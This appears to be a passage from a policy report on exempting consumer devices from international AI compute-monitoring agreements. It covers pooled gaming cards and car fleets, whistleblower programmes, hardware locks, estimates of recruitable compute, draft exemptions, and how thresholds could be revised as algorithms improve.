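Scher and Thiergart recognise that pooled gaming cards would be a major problem for monitoring, but think that attempts to combine large amounts of consumer hardware "would likely be detectable via whistleblowers or state intelligence". They say this in passing, while discussing training. Matching their example of 100,000 H100s would take 240,000 RTX 5090s. It is hard to imagine doing that without many suppliers and technicians, but a useful pool for inference can be far smaller.

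Whistleblower programmes are cheap and need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues point out that how well they work depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. If each person who knows about a pool has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that someone reports it that year is 10 per cent with five people, 64 per cent with 50 and 98 per cent with 200. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, and an operator would try to choose people less likely to talk.

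| Pool | Who would know | Would it probably come out? |
|---|---|---|
| A maker's fleet | Hundreds of staff, the customers, and owners who notice the electricity | Yes, unless a government protects it |
| A public pooling service | Thousands of device owners | Its existence, yes; what customers use it for, often not |
| An employer's computers | A few IT staff, and colleagues who notice warm laptops | Perhaps |
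| Gaming cards in one building | A few staff, suppliers and the landlord | Perhaps with 2,400 cards; unlikely with 40 |
| One model split between private homes | The members of the group | Unlikely |
| Computers infected by criminals | The criminals, and security companies that find the infection | The infection, yes; who is behind it, often not |

Scher and Thiergart's view holds best for a carmaker or phone maker. Such a company would need engineers to write and test the software and salespeople to find customers. It would also have to send the software to thousands of devices, where independent researchers could reverse-engineer it. The view is weakest for someone running a few dozen gaming cards in a rented room, although those cards are enough to exceed a limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

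A pool run by a government might involve hundreds of people and still stay secret, because anyone who talked could go to prison. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests anonymous reporting channels and guaranteed asylum for whistleblowers and their families. It also suggests that leaders publicly declare that taking part in a covert project is a serious offence, even for people following orders. Other states' intelligence agencies could also look for such a pool, but third parties would struggle to verify the agencies' reports.

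Reporting programmes also reduce privacy, since they encourage people to inform on colleagues and neighbours. Baker and colleagues describe programmes that are narrow in scope and keep reports out of public view. For an exemption, this could mean accepting only reports of joint use above the threshold, and not reports that someone owns a lot of hardware, since many people own several powerful computers for innocent reasons such as editing films. Baker and colleagues also warn that better lie detectors, which might make interviews more reliable, could be abused.

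### Locks on connections between chips

A technical lock is a feature of a device's hardware or built-in software that stops it from doing certain things. Most research on such locks concerns data-centre chips, and much of it aims to prevent training. Makers can already limit a chip's connections without redesigning it. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Nvidia's A800 and H800 were basically the same chips as the restricted versions, with their connections slowed to get below the 2022 export limit of 600 gigabytes a second.

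Scher and Thiergart calculate how slow the connections between groups of 128 H100s would have to be to prevent the groups from training a 405-billion-parameter Llama model together. In ordinary training, each group would need to send and receive 131 gigabytes a second. Methods that transfer less data might reduce this ten-thousandfold, to 13.1 megabytes a second, while text inference needs only about 85 kilobytes a second. They therefore suggest an illustrative limit of 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) a second in each direction. Loading the model at that speed would take 75 days, so the equipment would have to allow occasional fast transfers.

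Pooled inference sends little but text, so limiting home internet connections to speeds too slow for ordinary video would not stop it. No limit on internet speed could keep a gaming computer out of a pool and still leave the computer useful to its owner.

A fixed group is a set of chips that can exchange data at full speed only with one another. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed fixed groups in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a paper on technical features that could qualify advanced chips for exemption from export controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one way to build them. The chips would encrypt everything they sent, and whoever issued the decryption keys could control how many chips joined. Chips in large clusters often fail, so the system would also need a secure way to replace them.

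Fixed groups could be useful for desktop AI computers with fast network ports. A maker could lock each port to one other machine, so an owner could join two machines but not fifty. This would prevent large, fast clusters, but fifty machines could still answer separate requests over an ordinary network.

### Licences and signed software

Ansari also describes RAND's other design, Offline Licensing. A chip needs a digital licence that expires, and it falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance unless the licence is renewed. Ansari compares this to Intel On Demand, through which Intel's customers pay to switch on features already in their processors. In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommended that such licences apply primarily to data-centre chips. They would also suit a small server with a registered exemption for one use, since the regulator could refuse to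 renew the licence if the use changed. Requiring licences on household computers would let the issuer disable millions of people's machines.

A device with signed software runs only programs that carry a cryptographic signature from an approved source. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* mentions the iPhone, whose hardware is meant to block apps from outside Apple's App Store. Signed software works well for phones, cars and finished robots, because owners rarely need to replace the software, and it makes the computers less useful to anyone who buys them for a pool. But it doesn't restrain the maker, which holds the signing key and is the most likely operator of a pooled fleet. An agreement could require a second signature, from an independent laboratory, on any update that lets the devices accept outside work. On personal computers, mandatory signatures would prevent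 people from running programs they wrote themselves, a heavy restriction to impose when most owners will never join a pool.

Owners can attack any lock at home for as long as they like. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, security experts generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its signature checks, but most such attacks leave damage that an inspector could see. That damage helps reveal tampering in an inspected data centre, but it is much less useful for a gaming card that no inspector will ever examine.

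In 2021 Nvidia added a limiter to new gaming cards that roughly halved their speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more cards would go to gamers. Miners regained full speed in little more than a year. Limiting language models this way would be harder, because games now use AI to sharpen images and generate extra frames, and the limiter would have to slow down language models without affecting those uses.

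Makers could also build chips that report their location. CSIS describes the Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025 that would require security mechanisms on export-controlled chips, possibly including regular location checks. In one method, servers measure how long a chip takes to answer a message, which limits how far away it can be. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, costing less than $1 million in total over several years. However, the method is poorly suited to finding pools of exempt devices because it gives only a rough location. It could not distinguish 1,000 gaming cards in a warehouse from 1,000 in the surrounding town, and a more precise version would track the owners of phones and laptops.

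### Locks as a condition of exemption

Locks are easier to justify if owners can choose them. CNAS (2024) proposed that the US Department of Commerce define a set of security features and promise not to apply new export restrictions to chips that had them. An inference agreement could make a similar offer for products just above the performance threshold. A workstation card such as the RTX PRO 6000 could be exempt if it had an approved lock, and owners who wanted an unlocked one would register it. Some buyers might prefer the lock. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that many users in countries under American chip controls would want a way to prove their compliance.

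Few suitable locks exist yet. Ansari considers connection limits built into chips speculative, and says that built-in off-switches and meters still need research. He cites an estimate that meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. The estimate is for AI chips, and meters might take longer to spread among cars because people keep cars for many years.

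### Devices already sold without locks

Makers could add some locks to existing devices through updates. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes this for data-centre chips, while acknowledging that such measures would be imperfect. An update could restrict each chip to connecting only with an approved list of other chips, without any change to the hardware. Phones and many cars install updates automatically, so a new lock could reach most of them within months. But owners of gaming computers can refuse an update, and the operator of a pool has a strong reason to do so.

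Recalling unlocked devices would be expensive: buying back a million RTX 5090s at their list price would cost $2 billion. It would also be least effective against people who were pooling them, because they would be the last to sell. A requirement for locks, like the withdrawal of an exemption, should therefore apply only to new sales. Older devices would still count towards the threshold whenever someone pooled them.

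Once new cards have locks, pool operators will pay more for old ones, so dealers may begin to collect them. A pool that matched 1,000 H100s would need at least 2,400 second-hand RTX 5090s, which few private sellers could supply. Dealers in used hardware should therefore have to ask bulk buyers the same questions that wholesalers of new cards ask.

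## Calculating what an exemption leaves unmonitored, and revising it

All the exempt devices in a country together have an enormous amount of computing power, nearly all of it busy with games, photographs and office work, or idle. The part that matters to an agreement is the part that one actor could direct. A drafter can estimate it by multiplying four numbers for each kind of device and adding the results:

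**recruitable computing power = devices in use × H100-equivalents per device × share of time available × share one actor could recruit**

Suppose a country has ten million gaming cards. At the ratio Baker and colleagues use, each card is worth 0.33 H100-equivalents, for a total of 3.3 million. An actor that gains access to 1 per cent of the cards, each available 30 per cent of the time, has an average of 9,900 H100-equivalents.

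Only the 0.33 comes from a source, and the other three inputs are illustrative. Makers' sales records could supply the number of cards, and a survey of volunteers could supply the hours. The share that one actor could recruit is a forecast of behaviour, so no record can supply it.

The result is a daily average, which suits a limit on total computing. A limit on speed applies to the busiest moment, so its drafter should leave out the share of time. If all 100,000 recruited cards ran during the same seven hours of the night, they would provide 33,000 H100-equivalents during those hours. Both figures overstate useful output because pooled devices lose some efficiency.

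| Limit, in H100-equivalents | How many times 9,900 exceeds it | Recruited cards that would reach it | Share of the ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 620 | 162 | 1 in 62,000 |
| 100 | 99 | 1,010 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 10,100 | 1 in 990 |

No realistic correction to the inputs brings the result below 16. Anyone who can recruit one card owner in a thousand can exceed even the limit of 1,000. Folding@home's volunteers exceeded all three limits in 2020, though that pool was public and its members supported the cause.

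### Which input matters most

The formula is a product, so doubling any input doubles the result, but some inputs are more uncertain than others. The table varies one input at a time over a plausible range and keeps the others at their values in the example.

| Input | Low | High | Result, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in use | 5 million | 20 million | 4,950 to 19,800 |
| H100-equivalents per card | 0.15 (mostly mid-range cards) | 0.42 (all RTX 5090s) | 4,500 to 12,600 |
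| Share of time available | 10% | 50% | 3,300 to 16,500 |
| Share recruited | 0.01% | 10% | 99 to 99,000 |

The share of devices recruited can change the estimate a thousandfold, while no other input changes it by more than a factor of five. Better device counts would therefore improve the estimate very little. A drafter gains more by asking who already has the means to recruit devices, as the same calculation for a whole country shows. The device counts, hours and recruitment shares in that calculation are again illustrative.

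| Device | In use | H100-equivalents each | All devices together | Time available | Share recruited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, high-end | 100 million | 0.025 | 2,500,000 | 33% | 0.1% | 830 |
| Laptops | 50 million | 0.06 | 3,000,000 | 33% | 0.1% | 990 |
| Gaming cards | 10 million | 0.33 | 3,300,000 | 30% | 1% | 9,900 |
| Desktop AI computers | 200,000 | 0.13 | 26,000 | 67% | 1% | 170 |
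| Cars | 1 million | 0.25 | 250,000 | 42% | 20% | 21,000 |
| Robots | 100,000 | 0.26 | 26,000 | 33% | 10% | 860 |
| Servers with eight H200s | 20,000 | 8 | 160,000 | 50% | 1% | 800 |
| **Total** | | | **9.3 million** | | | **about 34,500** |

Cars have less than 3 per cent of the computing power in the table but account for 60 per cent of the result, because one carmaker can reach all the cars it has sold. The figure in the phone row is based on the assumption that the recruiter is an app developer. If a phone maker recruited 2 per cent of all phones, that figure would rise to 16,500.

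The total of 34,500 combines seven pools that would probably have seven different operators. It measures how much computing could be pooled under an exemption, but the largest single row is a better guide to what one actor could do.

### Three draft exemptions

The first draft exempts any device below the three limits tested earlier: 10,000 TPP, 2,000 gigabytes a second and 128 gigabytes of memory. It does not address pooling. The second exempts all phones, laptops, cars and finished robots, whatever their performance, and requires owners to register everything else. The third has the same performance limits as the first, and adds a country ceiling and an aggregation clause, under which anyone who directs more than 16 H100-equivalents of exempt devices loses the exemption for all of them.

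| Draft | Recruitable and unmonitored | Largest single pool | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance limits only | 33,700 | 21,000 (cars) | Makers, who must have products tested; owners of 20,000 servers |
| Device classes only | 23,700 | 21,000 (cars) | Owners of ten million gaming computers, 200,000 desktop AI computers and 20,000 servers |
| Performance limits, aggregation clause and country ceiling | about 11,000 | 8,900 (gaming cards) | As for the first draft, plus makers with large fleets, suppliers of bulk orders, and anyone who runs a small pool |

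The first draft removes only the servers from the total, and it still exempts a warehouse full of RTX 5090s.

Under the second draft, ten million gamers have to register, and the unmonitored total falls by only 30 per cent. The carmaker's pool, the largest, remains exempt. Adding gaming computers to the exempt classes would spare their owners from registering but bring the total back to about 33,600. It would also remove any ceiling on a single machine, so a "personal computer" with four RTX PRO 6000 cards, equivalent to about two H100s, would be exempt.

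The third draft makes every large pool illegal unless its operator registers it, so only the pools that operators hide remain unmonitored. The table estimates this remainder by multiplying each pool by the chance that nobody reports it within a year. As in the earlier illustration, each person who knows about a pool has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The carmaker's pool involves 200 people, which reduces its 21,000 H100-equivalents to an average of 370. The phone and robot pools involve 50 people each and shrink by almost two-thirds, while the other pools involve five people each and shrink by only a tenth.

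Nearly all of the remaining 11,000 is therefore the pool of gaming cards. Five people could hardly recruit 100,000 computers except by infecting them, and security companies would probably notice an infection of that size, so the figure for gaming cards is likely too high. However, a pool a tenth as large would be easier to hide and would still have almost 1,000 H100-equivalents.

The aggregation clause would let a thousand unrelated companies each direct 15 H100-equivalents of exempt devices, and a government could quietly encourage them to. Together they would have 15,000 H100-equivalents, more than all the hidden pools in the estimate. The country ceiling would prevent this if it limited the national total of such small pools to, say, 2,000 H100-equivalents, provided that anyone who pools more than one declares it. The ceiling could not sensibly apply to the devices people own, which in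 this example have about 180 times the computing power of the 50,000 chips that the AI Diffusion Rule allowed most countries.

A ceiling also disadvantages latecomers. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) warned that the Diffusion Rule's quotas had started a race among importers in each country. A company that obtained a security certification could have received more than six times the quota for its whole country, so the shortage would have fallen on firms without the certification. Under an inference agreement, a university laboratory that wanted to pool a dozen gaming computers in November might find that others had used up the national allowance by June.

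### Better algorithms and faster devices

Any threshold in these drafts will be out of date within a few years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If so, the smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks at the same rate. To give the same protection, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. A single RTX 5090, at 0.42 H100-equivalents, would exceed the limit after about three years and four months, and one of today's high-end phones would exceed it after almost six years.

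The computation needed may not fall smoothly. Scher and colleagues report an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced it by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. They worry most about advances of this kind because there might be little warning.

More recent models suggest a faster fall. GPT-4 used 38 times as much training computation as gpt-oss-20b, a more capable model released 29 months later, which amounts to a fall by a factor of about 4.5 a year. This is a single pair of models, and distillation may make the fall look larger than it was, but the comparison gives a drafter reason to treat a factor of three as cautious.

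All these figures concern training. For inference, the relevant quantity is the computing needed to produce an answer of a given quality, which no study cited here has measured directly. As a rough guide, the model size needed to match Gemma 4 31B's test score fell from 31 billion parameters to 7 billion between April and November 2026. Computing per token at that level therefore fell by a factor of 4.4 in seven months, which would be about thirteenfold over a year. Computing per answer probably fell by less, partly because a small model may write many more tokens before answering.

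Better algorithms are thus a reason to lower the threshold, while faster consumer devices are a reason to raise it. The RTX 5090 has about a quarter more TPP than the RTX 4090, which came out a little over two years earlier, so the top gaming card's TPP has grown by about 11 per cent a year. At that rate, it will exceed the first draft's limit of 10,000 in about four years. If the limit has not risen by then, gamers will have to register ordinary products.

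The two pressures come into conflict sooner than that. If the limit starts at 16 H100-equivalents and falls threefold each year, it will meet the rising performance of the top gaming card after three years. After that, no single limit can both exempt a gamer with one card and cover every cluster that would have worried the parties at the start. Starting at 100 H100-equivalents delays this by only a year and a half, and starting at 1,000 by about three and a half years.

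Koopmanschap and Barten see faster hardware as a second reason for concern, because it fits the same amount of computing into smaller facilities and eventually into consumer devices. They argue that raising the threshold to suit new products would make hidden clusters more powerful without making them easier to find. That is true of clusters, but the difficulty of finding them does not make the owner of a single new graphics card more dangerous.

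### The Power Mac G4

Apple's Power Mac G4 is the best-known case of a consumer product exceeding a limit on computing. In September 1999, Steve Jobs told an audience in Paris that the US government classified the computer as a supercomputer and prohibited its export to more than 50 countries (HPCwire, *Apple Tries to Get G4 Export Ban Lifted*, 1999). An Apple advertisement showed tanks surrounding the machine and, according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"*, ended by calling PCs with Intel's Pentium chips "harmless".

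The rules were less strict than the advertisement implied. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, describes limits measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, an exporter needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer, or above 7,000 MTOPS to any buyer. For civilian sales between those figures, the exporter had to notify the government, which had ten days to object. The 450-megahertz G4 had about 2,800 MTOPS, so a Chinese design studio could buy one unless an agency objected. Officials normally refused licences for only seven countries, including Iran and Cuba. Later accounts, such as Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*, still describe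 a ban.

By the time Jobs spoke, the government had already decided to raise the limit. Deans (1999), in *U.S. lifts computer export lid*, reported that President Clinton announced the rise on 1 July because personal computers had come to rival the supercomputers of less than five years earlier. But Congress had required by law that the president justify any rise in the notification level to it and then wait six months, so the new level of 6,500 MTOPS did not take effect until February 2000, after Apple had launched the G4.

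The limit above which computers needed a licence was 195 MTOPS in 1992. For countries such as China, it was 7,000 in 1996, 12,300 in early 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, so it roughly doubled every year for a decade. Enforcement did not keep up, and in January 2002 officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, including some computers that were no longer fast enough to need a licence. Clinton had said in 2001 that he favoured abolishing the controls because there was no meaningful standard to base them on, but the law required him to keep them.

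Pooling complicated those limits too. A congressional committee found in 1999 that Chinese users were linking slower computers together to get more computing power. Each time the limit for one machine rose, buyers could therefore assemble more computing power from machines that needed no licence.

Officials could raise the limit in 1999 at tolerable risk because a fast computer was only part of what a weapons designer needed. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that simulating a nuclear explosion also takes software and data from real tests, which the few countries that have them guard. Anyone with an internet connection can get an open-weight model, so raising a limit on inference to suit new products would add more risk than raising the limit for the G4 did.

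### Ways to revise a threshold

An agreement could set out the changes in its text in advance, such as dividing the limit for pools by three each year. Makers and owners would know years ahead which uses would need registration, and no government could block a change. But the rate would stay the same whatever researchers discovered. If the limit should have been divided by 4.5 each year, it would be more than three times too high after three years. The American government avoided this commitment in the Diffusion Rule. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security promised a three-year roadmap to give industry predictability, but declined to specify quotas for later years because security needs and the AI industry were changing.

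The limit could instead be set relative to the largest known AI cluster. If pools with less than a thousandth of that cluster's computing power were exempt, the limit would be 100 H100-equivalents when the largest cluster had 100,000, and 1,000 when it had a million. This makes sense if the parties fear falling behind one another, since a small pool matters less as the large clusters grow. It is a poor rule against dangers that don't depend on relative computing power, such as help with a biological weapon, because the limit would rise while better algorithms also made each H100-equivalent more capable. If the agreement stopped the largest clusters from growing, the limit would stay fixed while algorithms continued to improve.

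Scher and colleagues would have a technical body revise the size of cluster that must be monitored. Its director could immediately change the size if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, and either could veto the change. The technical body would also supervise medium-sized training runs, which would give it evidence of how much ability developers were getting from a given amount of computing.

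That is much faster than the six months that Congress imposed, at least for lowering a limit. Raising one would need the slower route, because the director could hardly call gamers' paperwork an emergency. The veto is the main weakness, because a government whose companies had built a business on exempt devices could let every reduction lapse. Owners who had registered during the thirty days would then learn to ignore the next reduction.

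One limit cannot serve both purposes, but an agreement can set one for single devices and another for pools of devices. The single-device limit could rise as the products on sale become more powerful, perhaps each year and by a published formula, so that ordinary buyers never have to register. The pool limit could fall as models improve, on the advice of the technical body. Lowering it would affect only the few people who choose to direct many devices. This arrangement works until a single exempt device can do what the parties wanted to prevent, which is only a few years away on the threefold estimate.

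### Restricting research to slow the fall

Scher and colleagues would therefore try to slow the fall itself. Their draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered machines, and the design of more efficient AI chips. They say the list might later have to include consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. They think the ban is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work. Inspectors would interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

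They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on hardware fail if algorithms keep improving, and that governments would then have to choose between monitoring home computers and giving up the agreement. Restricting a small profession seems less intrusive to them.

Critics can object that research bans move the surveillance from machines to people. A graduate student could break the law by publishing a better training method, and a teacher by explaining it, while officials decided which research was banned and could change the rules. It is also unclear how much the bans would help the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis and call for work to measure how far they would slow the fall.

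If a ban halved the pace of progress, so that the threefold fall took two years instead of one, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would drop to the level of the top gaming card after about five and a half years instead of three. Parties who needed time to agree on something better might value the delay, but the exemption would still fail eventually.

A ban would also be hardest to enforce on exempt devices. Scher and colleagues would leave training runs below 10²² FLOP unmonitored, and their definition of the methods used to create frontier models omits prompting and other techniques that do not change a model's parameters. A researcher can test many ideas for making inference more efficient on one gaming card at home, where no inspector would see it.
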